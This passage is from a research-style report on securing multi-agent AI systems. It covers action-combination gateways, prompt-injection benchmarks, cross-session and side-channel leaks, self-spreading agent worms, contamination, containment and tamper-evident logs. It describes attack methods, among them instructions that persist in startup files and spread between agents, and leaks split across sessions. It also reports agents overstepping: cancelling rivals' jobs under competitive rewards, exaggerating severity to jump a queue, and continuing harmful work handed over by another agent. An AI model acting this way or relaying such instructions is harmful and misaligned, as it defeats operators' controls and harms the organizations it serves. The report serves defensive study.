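4. When an agent proposes an action, the gateway checks whether its type would complete a prohibited pair with any type in the history. If so, the gateway refuses the action.
5. If the action passes this check and the others, the gateway adds its type to the history and lets it run.

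In the office, the operators could prohibit combining "read confidential data" with "send externally". The gateway would record the confidential read when Records read the bank details, and would then block Reporter's email, even though the two calls came from different agents. Records and Reporter have 1,200 possible pairs of actions between them, and this one rule covers every pair that joins a confidential read to an outside email. An agent further down the chain can add prohibitions but not remove any.

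The gateway also doesn't check what the email contains, so it would block an invoice reminder as well as a leak. The rule applies in either order, so if Reporter emailed anyone outside the company first, Records could not read confidential data for the rest of the session.

An attacker can sometimes avoid a prohibited pair of actions by taking a less direct route. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads a document, writes the contents somewhere else and then sends them through an internal channel. The operators can't prohibit reading followed by internal sending, because colleagues share documents that way, so they prohibit the ordered sequence "read, write, send internally". The gateway refuses any action that would complete this sequence, even if the agent has taken many other actions in between. The same rule would stop an honest agent from telling a colleague about a report after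 reading it and saving a summary.

The lists can be fairly short. The office software in one of the paper's tests had 32 tools, which the author sorted into 8 types and covered with 7 pairs and 8 sequences. Other test domains needed 3 to 9 pairs.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

The paper's Composition Soundness theorem concerns forbidden outcomes that require at least two types of action. If the list contains, for every such outcome, at least one pair of action types that the outcome requires, then no series of actions that the gateway allows can produce any of these outcomes.

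The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a forbidden outcome occurred. Then both actions in some prohibited pair must have occurred, one after the other. When an agent proposed the second action, the first was already in the history, so the gateway would have refused it. A similar argument covers the ordered sequences.

The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The list of prohibitions is complete. If the operators forget that an agent can also leak data by posting it on a web page, the gateway will allow the post.
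- The gateway admits actions one at a time. If Records and Reporter submit their requests at the same moment and the gateway checks both against an empty history, both pass.
- The list stays fixed for the session. Otherwise an attacker might get a prohibition removed halfway through.

The first assumption is the hardest to satisfy. The paper recommends that operators write down every outcome they want to prevent, find the shortest series of actions that leads to each one, and calculate what share of the outcomes their rules cover. But this share only counts outcomes somebody thought of. The rules for the office software scored 100%, yet four attacks that deleted files succeeded in testing because no rule prohibited reading followed by deleting.

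The third assumption allows exceptions that the operators settle before the session starts. If the declared task explicitly requires both actions in a prohibited pair, the system can lift the prohibition on that pair for the session. The manager's request at the start of this section requires both reading bank details and emailing an outsider. The office can't do the job without an exception, but granting one means the pair rule no longer stops a compromised Planner from leaking the details. Exceptions don't apply to the longer sequences, so operators could still prohibit some of the detours.

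### Tests that assume the model has obeyed

The rules were tested on two public collections of attacks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB). Both tests assumed that the model had already followed the attacker's instructions and checked only whether the gateway would allow the resulting action, so every attack succeeds without the rules.

| Attacks that succeeded | No rules | Full list | Incomplete list |
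| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent, data theft (544) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm (510) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| ASB, stealthy (200) | 100% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| ASB, disruptive (200) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The incomplete list for InjecAgent lacked only one pair of action types, yet data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%. One omission can undo much of the protection because many attacks may rely on the same pair.

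With the full list, 60.4% of the direct-harm attacks still succeeded. These attacks need only one harmful action that the agent already has permission to take, such as paying the wrong account, so there is no combination to prohibit. Stopping them requires checking the details of the action, which this system doesn't do. The 60 stealthy attacks that got through in ASB used two data-exporting tools that the test had mislabeled as "write". With the correct label, an existing rule would have blocked them.

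A third test used AgentDojo, which has live models carry out tasks in four simulated settings: office software, banking, travel booking and Slack. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack, and the test inserted the attacker's tool call after the model's first legitimate one. Without a defence, 75% to 100% of the attempts to send data or money out succeeded, depending on the setting, while none succeeded with the full system. In the office software, other checks also contributed, including one that requires human approval for risky actions.

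The success rate of attacks that deleted things fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and that of attacks that changed things, such as calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Most of that improvement came from comparing each action with the declared task. The comparison fails when the attack uses the same type of action as the task, as it did in 14 of the 18 attacks that succeeded. If the user has asked for a calendar entry, for example, the comparison gives the gateway no basis for blocking the attacker's entry.

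The author used separate runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 949 combinations of task and attack, to measure how much the system's checks reduced task completion. The share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. The largest drop in the stricter setting was in banking, where completion fell from 68.8% to 50.0%. These figures cover all of the system's checks, so the effect of the combination rules alone is unknown.

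The AgentDojo results are weak evidence that a defence needs combination rules. When the author ran Progent, a rival system that enforces hand-written policies on individual tools, it also stopped all the attacks and completed about as many tasks. InjecAgent provides better evidence, because removing a single pair there had a large effect.

### Attacks spread over several sessions

The author also designed 24 attack variants against the system, and 23 failed. In the successful one, an agent read confidential data and saved it in one session, then an agent sent the saved copy to an outsider in a second session. The gateway starts each session with an empty history, so neither session's history contained both halves of the prohibited pair.

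Data survives after a session ends because the places where agents store it don't reset. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads a secret from a configuration file. A later session includes the secret in a weekly digest, and another sends the digest out with a status update. By then, nothing marks the secret as coming from a protected file.

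A single permanent history would close this gap but make the office unusable, because once Records had read any bank details, Reporter could never email an outsider again. A workable history would have to track each piece of data through files and summaries, so that the gateway could refuse only messages derived from confidential data. *Bounded Agents* leaves this to future work.

Another option is to have a model read messages from many sessions and look for a plan. Azarafrooz tested two forms of this on two sets of 54 scenarios. One model judged each session alone, and the other read the whole log at once. The second set used milder wording and included some attacks that were invisible within any single session. Both methods' detection rates were about half what they were on the first set. The full log fit well within the model's length limit, so the model that read it missed attacks even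 though the evidence was in its input.

A third method, which gave the same model only the 50 most suspicious fragments, did best on both sets. This evidence is preliminary because Azarafrooz, who works at the company Intrinsec AI, used only Claude models and did not refine the prompts.

### Leaks that appear only when runs are compared

Some leaks would go undetected even with a complete history of every session. In an example from Pandey and colleagues, a scheduling assistant is allowed to tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The same slots are free whether an ordinary meeting or a confidential interview fills a certain hour, but the assistant offers slot 10 if it is the meeting and slot 11 if it is the interview. Both offers are truthful and permitted, but an outsider who knows the pattern can tell from the offer whether there is an interview.

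The assistant breaks the rule that two runs with the same authorized information must disclose the same thing. Because the rule compares two runs, a single run can't break it. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore approve every run, so it detects none of these leaks, however capable it is.

The researchers had nine language models judge the scheduling example. When the models saw one step at a time, eight of them approved every step in all 30 trials, and the ninth objected in 3. When they saw both runs together, eight recognized the leak in all 30 trials and the other in 17. Nothing in a single run was wrong, so the models that saw one step at a time lacked the information to detect the leak. The researchers also surveyed the published designs of six existing defences, without running the software, and found that none compares runs.

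No one knows how often agents leak information this way. Pandey and colleagues found no leaks in 80 scheduling episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Comparing runs is less conclusive for real agents than for the invented example, because a model's answers may vary by chance. It is safer to have the agent write its message from the authorized information alone. In the scheduling case, the part of the system that proposes times would never receive the reasons.

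### Agents that overstep without an attacker

All of these attacks involve somebody who wants the forbidden outcome. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, asked whether ordinary agents would misuse permissions broader than their assignments, with no attacker or hidden instructions. Permissions are commonly broader than assignments because companies usually grant permissions by role and assign work by task.

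In the main experiment, two agents running the same model each had to release a piece of software before a deadline. Written instructions assigned each agent its own release, but the system allowed either agent to cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi varied three things: whether the agents competed, whether the prompt listed actions against the other agent's release among the options, and whether it stated what those actions would achieve. Competing agents received the reward

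50 + (own score − other agent's score)/2.

An agent that scored 0 against an opponent's 100 would receive a reward of 0. If it cancelled the opponent's job, both would score 0 and its reward would rise to 50.

The table shows how many of 52 episodes in each condition included an action against the other agent's release.

| Reward | Action against the other agent | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
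| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent or competitive | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Listed with its effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Listed with its effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same tools and permissions throughout, so their reach stayed the same, but how often they used it rose from 0 to 52 out of 52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could cause such an increase by accident if its software started listing every available action in the prompt. An insider could also cause it deliberately, and the logs would contain only records of an agent using its own permissions.

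The newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better and never acted against the other agent in 100 episodes. However, 20 of those episodes didn't list the action, and the other models almost never took it in that condition either. When the two newer models explained a refusal, they usually cited harm or fairness rather than the limits of their assignment, so they might still exceed an assignment when the action seems harmless. Opus 5.5 also showed signs of recognizing that it was in a test.

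Kanchi then tried two defences in a second environment, where each agent had to resolve a security incident on time and both needed the same limited resource. One was a fixed rule that refused any action on an incident assigned to the other agent, and the other was a smaller model that judged each action before it ran. Both blocked every such action, though the fixed rule did so by design. Without a defence, the other agent missed its deadline in 15 of 40 episodes with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With either defence, it missed at most one.

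These are small simulations with two agents. In the software-release experiment, the agent that started behind never completed its own release, so it may have had no realistic honest way to succeed. Some logs are missing because 50 runs with Sonnet 4.5 crashed and the software deleted their partial records.

The agent that caused the one remaining missed deadline never touched the other agent's incident. The system gave the shared resource to the most severe incident first, and each agent set the severity of its own incident, so an agent could push the other out of the queue by exaggerating. Both defences allowed this because they checked only whose incident an action concerned. To refuse a false severity rating, an enforcement point would need information about the incident from a source other than the agent.

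## How a compromise spreads through messages and shared memory

An exaggerated severity rating can distort one queue, but when agents reuse one another's output, a false statement can reach every agent that relies on it. An attacker's instruction can spread the same way.

### Infection and contamination

In an infection, each agent that receives the attacker's instruction follows it and passes it on. If an email gets Intake to follow the instruction and repeat it in its own messages, Planner receives it next. If Planner also complies, the instruction reaches Records, Payments and Reporter, and the attacker may control all five agents after sending one email. The idea goes back to two studies from 2024. In Morris II, a self-copying prompt spread among email assistants, and in Prompt Infection, one spread among agents that message each other.

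In contamination, agents act on false data without following the attacker. If a forged invoice gives a new account number, Records may store it and Payments may later send money there. Both agents are doing what the company asked. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) say that an agent has adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. By this definition, Payments adopts the false account number when it sends the money, even if it never mentions the number to another agent.

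The two also need different repairs. Resetting every infected agent ends an infection if no copy of the instruction survives in a file or shared memory. Resetting the Payments agent leaves the number in the database, and finding every payment that relied on it requires a record of which inputs each output used.

### Why narrow permissions stop neither

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with its tools, but an infection spreads through the messages and files that agents need for ordinary work. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) tested four permission settings in one agent framework. With messaging turned off, the attacker's instruction stayed in the agent's files but couldn't spread. With file writing turned off, it spread but didn't persist. Only turning off both permissions prevented both spread and persistence, but this also stopped the agent from doing its job.

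Narrow permissions still limit the harm each infected agent can do, but an infection can move from an agent with few permissions to one with many. In another test by Zha and Wang, an infected agent that could only use files and messages passed the attacker's text to an agent that could run commands and use the network. The second agent then carried out the attacker's actions with its own permissions. An orchestrator is well placed to relay such an attack because its job is to turn the messages it receives into tasks for other agents.

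Contamination can spread without any agent exceeding its permissions. Even a token that specifies which account to pay gives no protection if the company took the account number from the forged invoice.

A more conventional kind of worm attacks the machines themselves. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tests one in an isolated virtual network, where a language model finds a flaw in each target machine, breaks in and installs a copy of the worm. Fixing the flaws would stop that worm but not an instruction that agents accept from one another.

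### The outbreak condition

Let d be the fan-out, meaning the number of other agents that read an infected agent's messages before someone stops it. Let q be the chance that a reader becomes infected and passes the instruction on. Each infected agent then infects

R = d × q

others on average. If the attack starts with one agent, the successive rounds contain 1, R, R², R³ and so on. When R is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the expected total is 1 + R + R² + ... = 1/(1 − R). When R is above 1, they grow until few uninfected agents remain. An outbreak can therefore sustain itself only if d × q is greater than 1, or equivalently if q is greater than 1/d.

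Epidemiologists call R the reproduction number. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for agents. There, d is the rate at which an infected agent reaches others divided by the rate at which infected agents recover or operators isolate them. Faster containment therefore lowers the fan-out even if the connections between agents stay the same.

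With five readers, q must exceed 20% for R to exceed 1. If q is 15%, R is 0.75 and an attack infects four agents on average, including the first. If q is 30%, R is 1.5 and the sixth round would infect about eight agents on average. Even then, there is a 17% chance that the first agent infects none of its five readers and the attack ends there.

A shared message board has a much lower threshold. If 100 agents use the board, each post has 99 readers, so a compromise can spread once q exceeds 1/99, or about 1%. Even with a model that resists 98 of every 100 posts, R would be 1.98. A low enough q is also hard to confirm by testing, because testers would need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that q is below 1%.

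Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, use published test results to estimate that a channel with ten readers is enough for an outbreak, even with the model that best resisted hidden instructions in one benchmark. With ten readers, an outbreak requires q, the chance that a reader passes the instruction on, to be above 10%. The estimate may be too pessimistic if the tests counted agents that followed an instruction without passing it on. It could also be too optimistic, because a test of harmful actions would miss an agent that refuses to carry out an instruction but still passes it on.

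Shared memory increases the fan-out over time. If ten new sessions read an infected entry every day and nobody deletes it for 30 days, the entry reaches 300 readers and the threshold falls to 0.33%. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* warns that undoing a compromise is much harder in such systems than with a single agent.

### When readers respond alike

The calculation of R uses one average q for all readers. Predicting how an outbreak will unfold also requires knowing whether readers respond independently. Xie and colleagues assume they do, treating each connection's attempt in every round as independent. Agents that run the same model are likely to violate this assumption.

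On the board with 99 readers and a q of 2%, a post infects an average of 1.98 readers. If the readers respond independently, the chance that it infects nobody is about 14%. If they all run the same model with the same instructions and always respond alike, the average is the same, but 98% of posts infect nobody and 2% infect all 99 readers at once. An attacker who can post 50 differently worded messages, each with its own 2% chance, then has a 64% chance of taking over the whole board.

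Real agents fall between these extremes because their instructions and histories differ and their output varies by chance. The correlation can still be strong. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

Averages can also mislead when a system contains different kinds of agents. Suppose each infected mail agent infects two coding agents but no other mail agents, while each infected coding agent infects 0.6 mail agents and no other coding agents. A test of either group alone would find no spread. Together they sustain an outbreak, because the number of infected mail agents grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 every two steps. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example with invented numbers, in which two groups each have a reproduction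 number below 1 on their own, but the combined system has one of 1.092. Isolating the agents and preventing the instruction from persisting lowers the combined number to 0.381.

### AgentWorm: measurements and projection

The most detailed measurements of an infection come from OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal agent that can operate a computer and send messages through many chat services. OpenClaw had over 40,000 active instances in April 2026. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified version in a private network and connected several agents through a simulated chat channel.

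A trial succeeded only if the victim stored the attacker's instruction in a file that it loads at every start, carried out a harmful task after restarting, and included the instruction in its response to a routine message. The instruction arrived through a web page, an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace or a direct message. The researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of these three routes, three harmful tasks and five models, for a total of 2,250.

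The attack succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. It succeeded most often through add-ons (82%), compared with 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages. In all 90 trials that tested persistence, the stored instruction survived five restarts.

Some of this success came from persistence. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 90%, so an attack that failed once was more likely than average to fail again. This is probably because some routes and tasks rarely worked on that model, however often the attacker tried.

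The researchers also started 90 chains in which each infected agent tried to infect the next, for up to five hops. Chains averaged 4.8 hops with add-ons, 4.1 with web pages and 3.0 with direct messages. Add-ons and web pages deliver the same file every time, whereas a model rewrites a direct message at each hop. After several rewrites, an order from a coordinator could read like a suggestion from a colleague.

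Zhang and colleagues then projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent contacts k others per cycle and that operators clean up a fraction g of the infected agents each cycle. Cleaned agents can catch the infection again. If s is the measured success rate, the reproduction number is

R = ln(1 + k × s) / −ln(1 − g).

The logarithms convert the rates per cycle into continuous rates. The paper's main projection uses five contacts and 5% recovery, which gives values from 21 to 32. An agent then stays infected for 20 cycles on average, so it has many opportunities to infect others. Recalculating with 50% recovery gives values of about 1.6 to 2.4.

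| Model | Measured success rate | R with 5% recovery | R with 50% recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 21 | 1.6 |
| GLM-5, Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 26 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 31 | 2.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84% | 32 | 2.4 |

Only the success rates in this table are measurements. In the projection, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R, which is 95% to 97% with slow recovery and 37% to 58% with fast recovery. Under the same formula, cleanup alone would end the outbreak only if operators cleaned more than two thirds of infected agents every cycle with the most resistant model, or more than about 81% with the least resistant.

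The number of contacts matters as much as the cleanup rate. With one contact per cycle, an average success rate of 63% and a recovery rate of 50%, R is about 0.7 and the infection dies out. Nobody has measured how many other agents an OpenClaw agent typically meets or how quickly owners notice an infection, so the range of 21 to 32 is a poor guide to what would happen outside the laboratory.

The success rate is also an imperfect estimate of the chance that an agent passes the instruction on. It is too low in one respect, because a trial counted as a failure if the victim spread the instruction but refused the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 passed the instruction on in 55% of trials, but its overall success rate was 40%. The rate is probably too high in other respects, because each victim faced up to three attempts of up to eight turns, without the competing messages and human onlookers of a real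 chat channel. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success rates in practice.

### Spread across frameworks and through a single handoff

AgentWorm mostly concerns one framework, although an adapted version of the attack also succeeded in 57% of trials on a second, Hermes Agent. In a study dated May 2026, Zha and Wang tested whether an infection can cross between frameworks. They used three open-source frameworks, whose names they withheld so that the maintainers could fix the flaws first. After one initial message, an infection passed through three hops within each framework and three across frameworks without anyone intervening.

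One worm relied on the files where agents keep pending tasks. The software rereads these files on a schedule, so an infected agent can send messages without waiting for someone to contact it. The interval between readings largely determines how fast the infection spreads.

These results show that infections can cross frameworks, but they don't give a reliable estimate of q. Zha and Wang report 100% compliance with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both old models by 2026, and leave detailed measurements for a later version. AgentWorm's trials are far more useful for estimating how often an infection succeeds.

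Wu and colleagues at Tencent published their epidemic account in September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorized message board in July. They ask how a group of agents could get out of control when individual agents rarely misbehave. They hypothesize that an agent may be unlikely to invent a harmful shortcut but quite willing to continue one that another agent has begun.

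To test this, they wrote 20 scenarios and ran each under three conditions. The agent received a legitimate task in the first and a direct harmful request in the second. In the third, it received a record of earlier work that ended just before a harmful action, with the instruction "Continue".

| Model | Legitimate task | Harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
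| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The percentages are the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the harmful action. Three of the four models were much more likely to continue another agent's harmful work than to agree to the same request made directly. Tests that only present harmful requests would therefore underestimate how readily these models continue such work.

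The form of the unfinished work also mattered. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate of harm was 85% with the full record, which included the harmful action ready to run, but zero when the researchers cut the record off at a quarter, half or three quarters of its length. With the partial records, GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm only when the record stopped at a complete tool call. An orchestrator might therefore reduce the risk by passing on findings without pending actions, though Wu and colleagues haven't tested this.

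The experiment covers one handoff and doesn't test whether the receiving agent would pass the plan on, so its 40% to 95% range does not estimate q in the outbreak condition. The researchers also used a modified model to write the harmful work instead of waiting for an agent to produce it. With one run per scenario, the legitimate-task results are too imprecise to show that spontaneous harm is rare, because zero cases in 20 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

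Wu and colleagues checked whether agents in supposedly independent tests could communicate. With the default settings of one coding tool, programs in two containers (isolated environments on the same computer) could exchange data over a shared network. Turning off the receiver's network access blocked the exchange. Agents could therefore have more connections than their operators' diagrams show.

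### Chains, hubs and shared boards

In a one-way chain, each agent passes its output to one other, so d is 1 and R can't exceed 1. An attack can still travel far along the chain. If each hop succeeds 96% of the time, as with AgentWorm's add-ons, the attack has about an 82% chance of getting through five hops. At 74%, the rate for direct messages, the chance is about 22%.

A hub, such as Planner in the office, limits an attack that starts at another agent but helps one that starts at the hub. Suppose each reader has a 20% chance of infection. To reach Payments, an infected Intake must first infect Planner, so the chance is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If all five agents read the same board instead, Intake's post reaches Payments directly and the chance is at least 20%. With the hub, though, an attacker who starts with Planner can reach every other agent in one step.

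Xie and colleagues compared how far contamination spreads from a supervising agent and from a worker. They gave one agent a plausible but false notice about a change of data source and counted how many agents relied on it. In LangGraph, the notice contaminated 100% of the system when it started with the supervising agent and 9.7% when it started with a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

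They also compared network shapes by estimating the chance that one connection transmits the claim in a single round.

| Network shape | Chance per connection | Share of agents that adopted the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain | 0.92 | 92% |
| Star, with one hub | 0.67 | 100% |
| Mesh, with many direct connections | 0.37 | 98% |

In the mesh, a much lower chance per connection was enough to reach nearly everyone, because agents heard the claim from several others. If five agents each have an independent 37% chance of convincing a sixth, at least one succeeds 90% of the time. The meshes in these tests used broadcast messages, so they most closely resemble a shared board. Nearly all their agents adopted the claim within three message steps. Reviewers didn't reliably prevent the spread. In five of the six frameworks, including some with an agent for checking quality, every agent ended up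 contaminated.

A second set of estimates, from *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), is consistent with the first. The reproduction number for unsupported claims was 0.86 when agents formed a ring, 1.13 when every agent was connected to every other, and 1.21 when a few agents had very many connections. The shape of the network therefore determined whether claims died out (below 1) or kept spreading (above 1).

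*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared two arrangements of six coding agents that shared a project. One infected agent tried to convert the others to a cause, such as protecting whales or putting AI in charge of humans. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if it clearly promoted the cause in its own memory file. When the first agent could message all the others, some causes spread widely. When it could message only one, which could then message the rest, few agents adopted the cause because it usually failed to spread beyond that second agent. The researchers had optimized the messages for the first arrangement, so an attacker who prepared for the second might do better.

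Whether an idea spread also depended on the model. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless causes spread more easily, including among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5.

### One false headline and 400 sellers

Agents that all read the same source can be contaminated without passing anything to each other. Wang and Saxena showed three models a fake news headline about a stock they held, and all three sold everything. They then simulated a market with 400 agents that made the same decisions. The headline caused a crash in every run, because all 400 sell orders arrived within one decision cycle.

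The outbreak condition would not have predicted this, because no agent had to pass anything on and q could therefore be zero. The harm in such a case depends on how many agents read the source and how similarly they react. The effect predates AI. In 2000, a fake press release cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes.

The simulated exchange used the same rule as American exchanges for pausing trading in large stocks, but the rule didn't trigger in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Two other controls did prevent the crash. One automatically froze orders without waiting for a model to decide, and the other enforced a fixed limit on losses. Both work whether or not the agents believe the headline. A similar rule in the office might hold every first payment to a new account until a person has phoned the supplier.

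### What stopped the infections

All of these infections took place in laboratories, mostly with agents in isolated networks, and the defenses that stopped them might work less well elsewhere. In AgentWorm's tests, OpenClaw's own sandbox reduced the success rate from 65% to zero. The sandbox runs all tools in a temporary environment that the software discards after the session. An agent could still try to save the attacker's instruction, but the change disappeared before the agent next started.

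Restricting which commands an agent could run prevented every harmful task, so the overall success rate was zero, but it did little to stop the instruction from spreading. Agents still stored the instruction in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, compared with 79% and 76% without the restriction. These agents did no harm themselves but could infect agents that lacked the restriction.

Few owners seem to use the sandbox. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub, and none turned it on. This is a small sample, since many were templates or backups and only 14 of the files they collected came from active deployments. Turning on the sandbox would protect the agent's startup files, but it wouldn't remove a false account number from a shared database or stop an agent from relaying an instruction before the session ends.

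Written warnings gave mixed results. In *Mind Viruses*, a short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. In AgentWorm's tests, general advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate only from 65% to 55%, and explicit rules against changing configuration files lowered it to 37%. The two studies used different models and attacks. A warning may work better against an attempt at persuasion than against an add-on whose instructions end up in the same trusted file as the warning.

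Zha and Wang propose labelling text by its origin instead. In their system, software outside the model marks every file that contains outside text or anything an agent wrote after reading it. An agent with powerful permissions can't load a marked file. After an agent reads outside text directly, the software stops it from sending messages, changing its memory or running commands. They prove that no infection can spread through files if the software labels everything correctly and checks every read. The system blocked all the attacks in their tests.

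They also report that the agents kept doing ordinary work, but give no figures. A strict version would be hard to use in the office, where Intake reads mail from strangers all day and has to tell Planner about it. The company would need a trusted program to clear each message first, for example by passing on only an invoice number, a date and an amount in fixed fields. That would leave an attacker little room for instructions, but a false amount would still get through.

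## What records of agent activity change once an attack is under way

A forged account number in the database costs the company nothing until Payments sends money to it, and every later payment adds to the loss. Good records help limit that loss because they help people notice the forgery sooner and find every agent that has used the number more quickly.

### How damage grows before anyone notices

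If Payments sends one payment an hour to the wrong account, the loss grows in proportion to the delay. An infection can grow faster. With a reproduction number of 1.5, it reaches about 5 agents after three rounds and about 21 after six, so doubling the delay more than quadruples the number of agents to repair.

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay in a smart-home service with three agents. A planner issues a schedule for the devices once, at startup. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions, switches a desk lamp and remembers earlier conversations. The third agent operates two other devices every five seconds and never reads the schedule. The researchers put a wrong entry in the schedule, which contaminated everything the assistant did after reading it.

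When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, all 20 bad lamp commands in a typical run could still be prevented. When it came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, 15 of the service's 81 tasks were already contaminated and the lamp had carried out 7 bad commands. The other 13 could still be prevented, and the first of them was due 7.6 seconds later.

Cancelling queued actions would not have helped much. In tests of seven other workflows, agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable actions when the alert came. The other 75 would come from agents that had not yet started the relevant work, so the operators had to work out which agents those would be.

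Outside the laboratory, delays vary widely. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* (Goli, 2026) contrasts two incidents. At the UK's AI Security Institute, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff contained the incident within an hour. In Australia, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public government files on 18 June, and the agency Services Australia did not hear about it until 10 September, 84 days later. The comparison is loose because the Australian figure includes any time between discovery and notification.

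### Four facts about every action

Suppose a stranger's email brings a forged invoice to Intake at 10:00, and at 14:00 the real supplier complains that no money has arrived. An investigator who wants to find the cause, and everything else it has affected, needs four facts about each action in between:

- The verified identity of the agent. If all five agents use the same key, the bank's log shows only that the office made a payment, and the investigator may have to suspend all of them.
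- The request the agent acted on. This links the payment to Planner's task, and Planner's task to the email that Intake read.
- The data the agent read. This shows that Payments took the account number from an entry that Records wrote at 10:04, and which other agents have read that entry since.
- The action itself, with its details. "Made a payment" is not enough to find the money without the amount and the account number.

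Logs often lack some of these facts. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, examined a draft internet standard for agent identity that lists seven fields every audit record must contain. The fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. The third fact, which agents used a faulty output, is probably the rarest. Zhan and colleagues reviewed the built-in controls of seven agent frameworks and protocols, and none could find those agents.

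*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a fuller design. Its records cover all four facts, plus the rules that software checked, any human approval, the result, and the versions of the code involved. When one agent delegates to another, the second agent's record points to the entry in the first agent's log that contains the request, so an investigator can follow the request from log to log, even between companies.

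### Keeping, protecting and interpreting a log

A company needs one solution to prevent intruders from rewriting its logs and another to make the logs detailed and clear enough for its staff to interpret, because doing one doesn't accomplish the other.

From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a given question. A company could therefore comply and still be unable to tell who had asked Payments to pay.

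The usual way to protect a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data changes the fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i).

Suppose a log has five entries and an intruder alters the third. The third entry's fingerprint no longer matches the value stored in the fourth, so a check reveals the alteration. But if the intruder deletes the fifth entry, the remaining four still pass the check. As *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, every initial part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log with its end missing looks the same as one that never had more entries. This weakness matters during an attack because the newest entries are the ones most likely to concern it.

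Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain by altering or deleting single entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone detected nine of the ten alterations and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those at the end of the log. The 90% detection rate overstates the protection, because a real intruder would target the end of the log and could remove as many entries there as they liked.

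The remedy is to keep the number of entries and the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't change them, which also exposes an intruder who replaces the whole log with a new, internally consistent chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) notes that the interval between outside copies determines how much recent history an intruder could remove without immediate detection. If the office makes a copy every 100 entries and writes one entry a second, up to 100 seconds of history are at risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the fingerprints on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. They consider this worthwhile mainly for disputes between organizations that share no trusted intermediary. For an internal audit, storage that nobody can overwrite is enough.

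A hash chain cannot protect a log entry that nobody wrote. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them only the harness, the software that runs the agent, writes the record. According to Zhao, the study also introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into such records. A hash chain that the harness kept over its own log revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the harness revealed all 28.

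The outside log can be one that already exists, such as the mail server's. In an invented case from Zhao, an agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server delivered four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Comparing the two logs reveals the gap but not who sent the email, because the account is shared. Identifying the sender would require a separate identity for each agent.

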